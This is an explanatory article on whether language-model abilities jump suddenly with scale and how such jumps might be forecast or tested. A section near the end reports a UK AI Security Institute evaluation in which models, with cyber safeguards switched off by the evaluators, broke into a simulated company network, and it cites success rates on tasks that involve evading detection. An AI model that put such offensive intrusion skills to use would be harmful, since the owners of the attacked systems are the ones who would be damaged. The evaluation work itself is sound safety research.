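| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| C4 (web pages) | 3.58 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
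| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |

The first two models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages is far better on MMLU and slightly worse on PIQA. The third has the lowest loss on general text but does worse than the first model on the tests. A loss threshold found with one training set therefore can't be applied to models trained on another.

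The study provides less evidence about accuracy, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which can fall even as wrong answers become more probable. One Mamba model followed the fitted curve on ARC-Challenge without ever beating chance, so a smooth curve of this kind can accompany either flat accuracy or a jump. The researchers also trained only small models themselves, with around 420 million parameters, and used only standard training methods. They mention other researchers' work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relation between perplexity and accuracy.

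Size can still be a cause of better scores even if it makes no difference at equal loss. Similarly, a drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure would show no benefit if we compared patients with equal blood pressure. A larger model trained on the same text usually reaches a lower loss, and lower loss goes with better scores. But if size helps only by lowering loss, a jump "at 60 billion parameters" may only mark the size at which one particular training recipe reaches the necessary loss.

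### Progress without larger training runs

Size is an even poorer guide to what current models can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only more compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research.

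Pretraining loss misses part of this progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer points out that the loss does not reflect this stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives examples using an index of general capability:

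| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is clearly the best of the four at predicting text but ranks third on the index. Three Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A chart of recent models ordered by loss can therefore put them in the wrong order of ability. Because the index combines many tests, these figures do not show whether any two-choice score jumped.

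Charts that mix models released at different times have a similar problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model released two years after another would perform as if it had been trained with 36 times its actual compute. Two models trained with similar compute could then differ greatly in ability, and the rise between them on the chart would look like a jump.

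It may be impossible to divide the credit exactly between size and method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design saves about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Asking how much of the gain is due to the design is then like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a real case, in which the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, over the older LSTM design grows with scale.

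This kind of interaction can itself produce jumps. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps helped only those trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Both the prompting method and the scale were necessary for the gain.

### Identical models with different outcomes

The random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, also differs between training runs, but charts don't show it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers at Harvard tested how much the seed matters by training small models of each size with 250 seeds on a counting task and 200 on an addition task.

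Both tasks tested whether a model could handle longer problems than those it was trained on. In the counting task, the training sequences had at most 30 numbers and the test sequences had 60. In the addition task, the numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. At many model sizes, models that differed only in their random seed formed two clusters, one that generalized well and one that failed, even when error was measured on a continuous scale.

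Size affected the outcomes in two ways. On addition, no model below a minimum size generalized, and highly successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, or at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Above that minimum, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success at a larger size. Someone who trained one model per size would most likely notice that later switch and mistake it for the point at which the task becomes learnable.

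These experiments provide clearer evidence than comparisons between PaLM and GPT-3 that size is a cause, because the data and training procedure stayed the same. Increasing size changed the probability of success gradually.

The researchers also looked for clusters in a real language model. Training large models from scratch many times would be too expensive, so they took the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% and the others scored at or above the chance level of 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained on the same mixture, consistently scored around chance or better.

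This is weaker evidence about jumps from chance, because the runs near 0% did not produce valid answers. The two clusters differ mainly in whether the model had relearned the multiple-choice format. Still, the runs also clustered when the researchers measured loss on the answers (p < 0.001), while training loss was spread smoothly across runs around a single peak. So two runs can predict text almost equally well but score very differently on a test.

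Size had a less favorable effect on a grammar task in which models turned statements into questions. Their training examples fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and an incorrect rule, which moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Across 80 seeds, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy on such sentences. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, but in a few runs they followed the incorrect one.

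### One training run per size

An invented model family shows what this does to an ordinary scaling plot. Every run either fails and guesses, scoring 50%, or succeeds and scores 90%. Size changes only the odds:

| Parameters | Probability of success | Average accuracy over many runs | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5% | 52% | 50% |
| 2 billion | 20% | 58% | 50% |
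| 4 billion | 40% | 66% | 50% |
| 8 billion | 60% | 74% | 90% |
| 16 billion | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 95% | 88% | 90% |

Average accuracy never rises by more than 8 points per doubling in model size. With a single run at each size, though, 55% of such families would show one clean jump of 40 points, at a size that varies from family to family. Another 44% would rise and then fall back at least once. A drop at a larger size is therefore a useful warning that an earlier jump may have been luck, but luck can also produce a clean jump with no later drop.

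Using the same seed number for every size does not control for the starting weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* points out that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. In the counting experiments, one seed number gave a sudden jump across sizes and another gave an almost straight line.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models. The clearest clusters come from small networks that had to go beyond their training examples, and random variation is usually milder on problems that resemble the training data. PaLM's jump on Word-in-Context was measured in one original training run per size. Accuracy climbed gradually during the largest run, but this does not show how often other runs of that size would do the same, or whether another run with 62 billion parameters might have beaten chance.

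### The order in which models learn skills

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that skills appear in a fairly regular order, even if luck affects whether a model learns a particular skill. The study followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training. It tested them on 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks made by chaining simple ones. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both forming the word and writing it in capitals.

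A skill counted as learned once accuracy on it first exceeded 80%. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the order of learning in all 45 pairs of models. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The models learned copying early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally many of the composite tasks.

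The result depends on the fixed cutoff. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. The researchers suggest that a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task. The fixed cutoff also has a drawback, because it ties all the tasks a model never learned for last place. Two models' orderings can therefore agree partly because the models fail at the same tasks.

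Such ties may explain another pattern in the correlations. The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters correlated more strongly with a Pythia model with 1.4 billion (0.92) than with the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion (0.72), even though Pythia was trained on different data. Models of similar size may learn skills in a similar order, or they may stop improving at a similar point.

In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task after both of its parts or at the same checkpoint. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the two parts, and in 3 before both. These results moderately support the hidden-steps explanation. The exceptions show that a model does not always need the parts in the form tested. In the three strongest exceptions, one part was naming a word's first letter, which may be harder as a separate exercise than within some longer ones.

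This study does not show that models learn skills suddenly, because even a gradual curve has a first point above 80%. Liu and colleagues deliberately measured the order in which skills appear, not how steeply accuracy rises. On sudden changes, they cite 2025 work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found frequent breakthroughs during training that a smooth overall loss curve hides. The abrupt start of symbol binding in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model is a clear example of a sudden change.

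Small Transformers abruptly begin to add successfully as their size increases, but the steps between the sizes tested were large. Going from one attention head to two doubles the network's width and roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer, and there is no intermediate depth between two and three layers.

### From training time to model size

A skill that appears suddenly during training can also produce a jump across sizes. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model acquires a skill after 1,200 billion tokens, and each doubling of size halves the number of tokens needed. If every model trains on 400 billion tokens, the jump falls between 2 and 4 billion parameters. With 800 billion tokens, it falls between 1 and 2 billion. In this example, the size at which the jump appears depends on how long the developers trained the models, and the skill doesn't require any particular size.

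The amount of training may have affected the early results on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model needed about 400 billion tokens to beat chance on the version with answer letters, whereas all the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion. The two families had different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The results on loss give some reason to treat an unfinished large model like a finished smaller one. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes, saved at different stages of training, fell on the same curve if their training data were the same. But developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters towards the end of training, and an unfinished model has not gone through that phase. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used unfinished models because they could not afford to train thousands of models to the end.

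More training cannot always make up for a model's small size, either. In the counting experiments, single-layer models learned to count almost perfectly up to the length they were trained on. None of them could count to twice that length, whatever their width or seed, but many deeper models could.

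## Can a jump be predicted from smaller models?

Predicting a jump is hardest while every available model still scores at chance, because those scores give no trend to extend. Suppose accuracy on a two-choice test follows an S-curve from 50% to 100%:

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−4 × (log₁₀ N − m)))

N is the number of parameters, and m is the base-10 logarithm of the number at which the curve reaches 75% accuracy. One researcher thinks the curve reaches 75% at 100 billion parameters, and another thinks it does so at 1 trillion. For a model with 4 billion parameters, their curves give accuracies of 50.2% and 50.0%, and it would take more than 400,000 test items to tell these apart. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the curves give 75% and 51%.

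A curve fitted to small models can be far off for larger ones. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition where weak models score near zero. The curve predicted a score of almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

### Why the wrong option matters

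The scores that researchers want to forecast change less regularly with training compute than the probabilities used to calculate them. In a 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues traced individual questions through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests, including the two-choice tests PIQA and Winogrande. For each question, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute across saved versions of the models in each family.

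On ARC-Challenge, the test of school science questions, compute and the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Undoing the logarithm didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. But after rescaling the probabilities to the available options, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other tests showed similar patterns.

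The rescaling does the damage because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. An invented Word-in-Context item, with "no" as the correct answer, shows how this works:

| Model | Probability of "no" | Probability of "yes" | −ln of the correct probability | Share for "no" | Brier | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.43 | 0.64 | Wrong |
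| Large | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.37 | Right |

The probability of the correct answer, "no", doubles at each step, so its loss falls by 0.69 each time. A researcher with only the first two models could have forecast the large model's loss exactly. But the medium model still gets the item wrong, and its share for "no" is lower than the small model's because the probability of "yes" grew even more. To predict that the large model would answer correctly, the researcher would also have needed to know that the probability of "yes" was about to grow much more slowly.

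The Brier score does not fix this, although it is continuous. With two options, it depends only on q, the correct option's share, so it adds no information beyond q. In the example, it gets worse between the small and medium models and then improves. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that switching from q to the Brier score had little or no effect on the correlations.

Forecasting average probabilities over many items isn't enough to forecast accuracy either. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.3 on each of two items. If it gives the wrong option 0.2 on both, it answers both correctly. If it gives the wrong option 0.05 on one and 0.35 on the other, the average is still 0.2, but it answers only one correctly.

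Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every item. The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, so it may be possible to find such trends. However, for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Two-choice tests should be the simplest place to try this because each item has only one wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether such trends can be extrapolated.

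### From compute to loss to accuracy

A common forecasting method avoids single items and works in two stages. It first predicts the pretraining loss of a larger model from its compute, using the power law, and then converts that loss into accuracy. For the second stage, researchers often use a logistic curve, which can be written as

accuracy = g + h / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Here g is the chance level, h is the height of the rise, L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k is the steepness of the rise. The method needs some models on the rising part of the curve, because models at chance can be used to estimate only g.

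Even with a good curve, a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted accuracy. This makes the method least reliable for sudden rises, which are the ones people most want to predict. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and the predicted loss is off by 0.02 near the middle of the rise. The predicted accuracy is then off by 2 points if the steepness k is 10, and by 15 points if k is 100.

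The first stage requires careful tuning of the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. The result depended most on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they had tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they saw no regular curve. With 64, the curve was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings, so a badly tuned small model can make the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Even after careful tuning, small errors accumulated when the researchers extended the curve.

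The second stage often has no regular curve to fit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 paper also led by Lourie, reanalysed models from two earlier projects and concluded that scaling is unpredictable more often than not, even when the training data and the text used to measure loss stay the same. Lourie and colleagues put the share of tasks that scaled reliably at 39%.

The other 61% of tasks were irregular, but not all of them had jumps. Some showed no trend, on others accuracy rose and fell, and others had "breakthroughs", which are closer to a jump. According to the 2025 analysis, better ways of measuring and fitting could make more tasks predictable, and the two projects may share biases.

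When a whole model family scores at chance, researchers can take the second stage from other models. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Held did this for the largest model in Delphi, a family built to study the effects of scale. The method assumes that the same loss leads to the same accuracy in both groups of models. That assumption seems risky, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in their experiments that the relation between losses shifted with the training data.

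### Fine-tuning small models to bring the rise forward

Another approach is to fine-tune small models so that they rise above chance earlier. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) take models that score at chance when given a few examples in the prompt, fine-tune them on the task with varying amounts of data, and note where accuracy begins to rise. With more fine-tuning data, accuracy begins to rise in less capable models.

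Suppose models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples start to beat chance at 10²¹ FLOP, those fine-tuned on 1,000 at 3 × 10²¹, and those fine-tuned on 100 at 10²². Models without fine-tuning will then probably need more than 10²² FLOP. Snell and colleagues fit a curve, which they call an emergence law, to such results and use it to estimate when models given only a prompt will start to beat chance.

They tested the method on four tasks on which large open models already scored above chance, so they could compare forecasts with known results. One of the four, CoLA, asks for a yes-or-no judgment of whether a sentence is acceptable English. In some cases, the method accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute as the smaller ones would score above chance.

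Predicting performance at four times the compute is useful for a developer planning the next model, but it would not have been enough to predict the best-known jump. That jump came between PaLM's versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and the larger one used more than eight times as much compute. Because the method works only "in some cases", a forecaster also needs to know beforehand which tasks it suits.

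The forecast can work even if researchers don't know why small models fail, provided the point at which accuracy rises shifts in a regular way as the amount of fine-tuning data changes. Fine-tuning may teach small models the form of the question, the skill itself or both. The forecast could fail if fine-tuning teaches them a shortcut that larger models would not learn from pretraining.

### Extrapolating a training run with a neural network

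*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted curve with a small neural network called NeuNeu. Its inputs are a model's accuracy at earlier points in training and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 individual words of ordinary text. Average loss would hide some of this information, because two models can have the same average but be good at different words.

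NeuNeu learned from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of training text. For each new run, it used accuracies from the first 20% of training to forecast the later ones. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, although the researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which would normally have to be predicted.

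The results include three two-choice tests. The table shows average errors in percentage points and, for comparison, the error from always predicting the average accuracy in the training data:

| Test | Always the average | Logistic curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Winogrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

On PIQA, NeuNeu is clearly better than the logistic curve. On Winogrande the gain is small, and a forecast that uses no information about the model is off by only 3.5 points, so there was little change to predict. BoolQ remains hard for every method, and another curve, which allows for a change of slope, did slightly better on it than NeuNeu.

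The tests also included model families that NeuNeu had not seen, with up to 12 billion parameters, and one model of a different design. On these models, logistic curves had errors about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models, and NeuNeu's advantage grew. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time, so its stated uncertainty was about right overall.

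These results do not show that NeuNeu can predict a jump, because a method can have a low average error if it predicts many flat stretches well but misses the rare sudden rise. NeuNeu also uses a model's early accuracies to predict its later ones during the same training run. Predicting the accuracy of a larger model before its training begins is a different problem, because that model has no early accuracies to use.

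### Giving small models part of the solution

van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier until small models can score on it, and measure how much help they need. They use three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt.
- Masking shows the whole solution but hides some of its words at random.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, which has seen the solution, influence the choice of each token.

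The amount of help is the hint level H, and H = 0 is the original test. With truncation and masking, H = 1 means that the model sees the whole solution, except for a direct statement of the answer. The researchers fit one formula to the scores of all the small models at all hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters. F is the floor at which accuracy stays flat, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. β₁ and β₂ describe how much scale and hints help, and β₃ shifts the curve. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the researchers insert its C and set H to 0.

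In the formula, a hint substitutes for scale. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, showing the model the whole solution helps as much as three tenfold increases in compute. Scores with hints can therefore reveal the curve's slope while scores without hints are still flat.

Across five combinations of model family and test, forecasts made with hints had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard S-curve fitted to the same models without hints. The forecast that averaged truncation and masking was more accurate than the S-curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. For the two Qwen2.5 models where the S-curve was off by 88 points, the hinted forecast was off by 3.

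The longest forecast was of how a Delphi model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Logit mixing, using only Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and the prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOP.

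This is a thousandfold extrapolation in compute, whereas NeuNeu's forecasts covered at most the last four fifths of a run. Comparing their average errors therefore doesn't show which method is better. The 21-point figure for standard curves also comes from cases where a flat start makes prediction hardest, because the researchers left out combinations in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero.

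Variation between random seeds matters here too. The logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 10.2 points with only the original training run at each Delphi compute level, and 3.3 points with up to three runs per level. The extra runs improved the forecasts about as much as hinting improves on a standard curve in some of the cases above.

Few model families are suitable for repeating the test. Of the five in the study, only Delphi was built as a series with one training recipe. The other four are families of released models that may differ in more than size, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the formula.

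### Would hints work with a floor of 50%?

All the tests in *Hinted Scaling Laws* have a floor near 0%. The formula itself allows a floor of 50%, by setting both F and L to 0.5. The invented figures below use A = 1, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −48:

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 50.1% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| 10²² FLOP | 50.9% | 63.4% | 94.0% |
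| 10²³ FLOP | 56.0% | 86.6% | 99.1% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 75.0% | 97.6% | 99.9% |

The first two models score almost exactly at chance without hints, but their scores differ by up to 19 points when they get hints. A researcher could fit the formula to those two rows and forecast the 75% in the last row.

Noise makes a jump harder to predict when smaller models score around 50% than when they score near zero. Measuring an unhinted score of 50% as precisely as one of 1% takes about 25 times as many items. A score that starts at 50% can also rise by at most 50 points, compared with about 100 for a score that starts near zero.

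Designing the hints is a greater obstacle. A two-choice answer is a single yes or no, and a hint that gives it away says nothing about the model. Suppose a researcher simply reveals the answer on a share H of the items. A guessing model then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × H, whatever its size. Such hints raise the score but reveal no trend with scale. A useful hint has to leave some work that better models do better. (van Adrichem and colleagues also tried revealing answers at random on their own tests, and their other hints gave better forecasts.)

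The method would suit Navigate, the task about returning to the starting point, because a hint could give the walker's position after the first few moves and leave the rest to the model. A partial solution to a Word-in-Context item is harder to devise. Explaining what "bed" means in one sentence might help, but explaining it in both would nearly give away the answer.

Some models cannot use even a complete solution. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% on GSM8K when the prompt contained the full solution. On a two-choice test, such a model would probably stay near 50% at every hint level, leaving the researcher with only a flat line to extrapolate. Logit mixing can avoid this problem, but it needs a stronger model, which may not exist if the aim is to forecast the next frontier model.

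### A security test that went from never to always

Safety teams want to know whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous that current models cannot. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that results on one such test changed completely between model releases. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no planted route in, and a model passes if it finds its own way to break in.

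AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than how they would respond to an ordinary user.

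Twelve successes in 12 runs leave some doubt about "always", since the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 76% to 100%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's zero successes also came from 12 attempts, its interval is 0% to 24%. Even with this uncertainty, the difference is far too large to be luck.

The floor here is 0%, and a pass requires a whole chain of steps, so gradual improvement could produce a steep rise. AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute also counted the steps that models completed. Suppose each step succeeds independently and a model stops at its first failure:

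| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Share of runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

From the first row to the second, the number of steps completed would double, while a pass/fail score would hardly change. Pass rates on the earlier test were also between 0% and 100%. AISI reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

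The two models on either side of the jump differ less on shorter tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on individual network attack tasks, 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 51% and 52% on evading detection. These figures fit the idea that small gains on the parts of a long attack can decide whether it succeeds, but they do not measure the steps in Zero Energy.

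The models in this case are successive releases that may differ in training method and data, so the case is not evidence about size. It does show how hard forecasting can be, since a safety team that had only GPT-5.6 Sol's pass/fail results would have seen only zeros. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to such tests by replaying part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it. They have not tried this, and it would require already having a successful attack.

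### When the date matters more than the threshold

Governments and safety teams usually need to know when a capability will arrive, as well as the loss or compute at which it will appear. If a jump is tied to a certain pretraining loss, its date depends on how fast developers lower that loss. In their analysis with Cunningham for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

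Suppose a capability appears once the loss falls 0.1 below its current level. That would take about four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. A team could therefore predict the threshold perfectly and still get the date wrong by years.

The new rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the rapid fall came from catching up, and the pace should slow once the backlog is used up.

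Other measures do not all show the same acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR researchers noted in December that OpenAI's loss had departed from its trend but two indices of general capability had not. They suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which the loss on single tokens would not capture. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, around the time that models that reason at length before answering arrived. The fourth measure, which still followed a single straight line, allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

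Kaplan thinks loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but such a forecast leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. If a capability seems eight months away based on its loss threshold, reinforcement learning could produce it sooner in a model that has already finished pretraining.

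## How does one test a claimed jump?

In an invented example, a developer tests five of its models on 200 questions. Each question gives a short passage and two possible conclusions, A and B, and the model must pick the one that follows. A is correct for half the questions.

| Parameters | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval | Doublings in size since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
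| 1 billion | 100 | 50% | 43–57% | |
| 3 billion | 102 | 51% | 44–58% | 1.6 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 50% | 43–57% | 1.4 |
| 70 billion | 104 | 52% | 45–59% | 3.1 |
| 400 billion | 180 | 90% | 85–93% | 2.5 |

The developer claims that the ability to draw conclusions appears suddenly between 70 and 400 billion parameters. The checks below start with those that need the fewest resources. Results outside the table are also invented, unless a source is named.

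### Checks on the existing models

The confidence intervals support a real rise. The last two scores differ by 38 points, which is more than nine standard errors if the items are independent. If the developer had written all 200 items from 10 templates, and items from the same template had the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found for mathematics problems, the difference would be only 2.4 standard errors.

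If the first four models answered by coin flip, their scores would be this close together only about 3% of the time. Scores vary much less for a model that picks A on 95% of the items regardless of content, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points instead of 3.5. The narrow range is therefore a reason to suspect that the small models pick one letter on most items.

The next check is the baseline. The classes are balanced, so always answering A scores 50%. The developer should also test the largest model without the passages. A score near 50% would not weaken the claim. A score of 85% would mean the model mostly uses cues in the wording of the conclusions, and the jump would be weak evidence of better reading.

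The developer tests for a preference for one letter by asking every question again with the two conclusions swapped. Averaging each item's two margins cancels the preference. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model had picked A on 96% of the items, and the averaged margins give accuracies of 50, 52, 55, 63 and 90%. This would change the verdict, because in the margin model a preference that strong lowers an accuracy of 63% to about 52%, so it would have hidden most of the early progress. The new scores also fit a smooth curve. If the ratio of mean margin to spread grows as size^0.65, accuracy should be 51, 52, 54, 66 and 90%, and all five scores are within one standard error of these values.

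If the averaged margins still give about 50% for the four smaller models, the next step is to examine the size of the margins. On a balanced test, a guessing model's average margin is close to zero however confident the model is, which avoids the problem with the Brier score. An average that rises steadily from 1 to 70 billion parameters would show progress that is not visible in accuracy. The gain in sensitivity is limited, however. If the margins follow a bell curve, using them instead of right and wrong answers has the same effect as adding about 57% more items.

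Plotting each item's margin against model size can reveal more than plotting the average. If the margins rise for half the items and fall for the other half before the jump, the small models are following a shortcut rather than guessing, even though their accuracy is 50%.

The last check on the existing models is to score the full text of the conclusions instead of the letters, using the same format for all five models. If the 70-billion-parameter model scores 75% this way, most of the jump comes from learning to answer with a letter.

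### Checks that need new items or new training runs

Testing on 2,000 newly written items would narrow the 95% interval around a score of 50% from about ±7 points to about ±2. If the 70-billion-parameter model then scored 57%, the rise would have started before the supposed threshold. New items also test for memorized answers. If the largest model fell from 90% to 70% on them, about half of its lead over chance would have come from something specific to the old items. Du and colleagues considered 100 items too few for one of their Chinese tests, so they added its training questions to the evaluation.

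*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes measuring performance more finely without adding test items. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe one such approach, in which one samples answers to each problem until the model succeeds. This works for problems that a weak model solves once in a thousand attempts. On a two-choice question, however, a model that guesses succeeds after two attempts on average, so the method cannot distinguish guessing from weak ability.

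Training more models with different random seeds can show whether the two largest models are typical of their size. If one of four new runs with 70 billion parameters scored 90%, that size would be large enough to succeed, and more parameters might only improve the odds. Failures are less informative, because even if all five runs at that size scored about 50%, the true chance of a run succeeding could still be as high as 45%. With many runs, Hartigan's dip test can check whether the scores form more than one cluster by measuring how far their distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* used it on 80 runs, which would be far too expensive at 70 billion parameters.

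A model with about 170 billion parameters, the midpoint between the last two sizes on a logarithmic scale, would be especially useful. Training it on the same number of tokens would take a little over 40% of the largest model's compute. If it scored about 65%, the claim of an abrupt switch would be wrong. If it scored 50% or 90%, the rise would have to occur within a factor of about 2.4 in size instead of 5.7.

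Testing versions of the largest model saved during training is a substitute that takes less computing. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy jumped between sizes of Meta's OPT models. Accuracy on these tasks rose gradually during training, although it varied a lot from one saved version to the next. A gradual rise during training would weaken the developer's claim of a jump but not refute it, because a partly trained large model may differ from a fully trained smaller one.

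Researchers who cannot train their own models can test a claimed jump on other developers' models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that a smooth but steep curve can look discontinuous when it is drawn from five models spread over many orders of magnitude of scale. They collected 77 base models from 21 families and replaced training compute with a measure of general capability, calculated from the models' scores on standard tests. Within each family, the main component of this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

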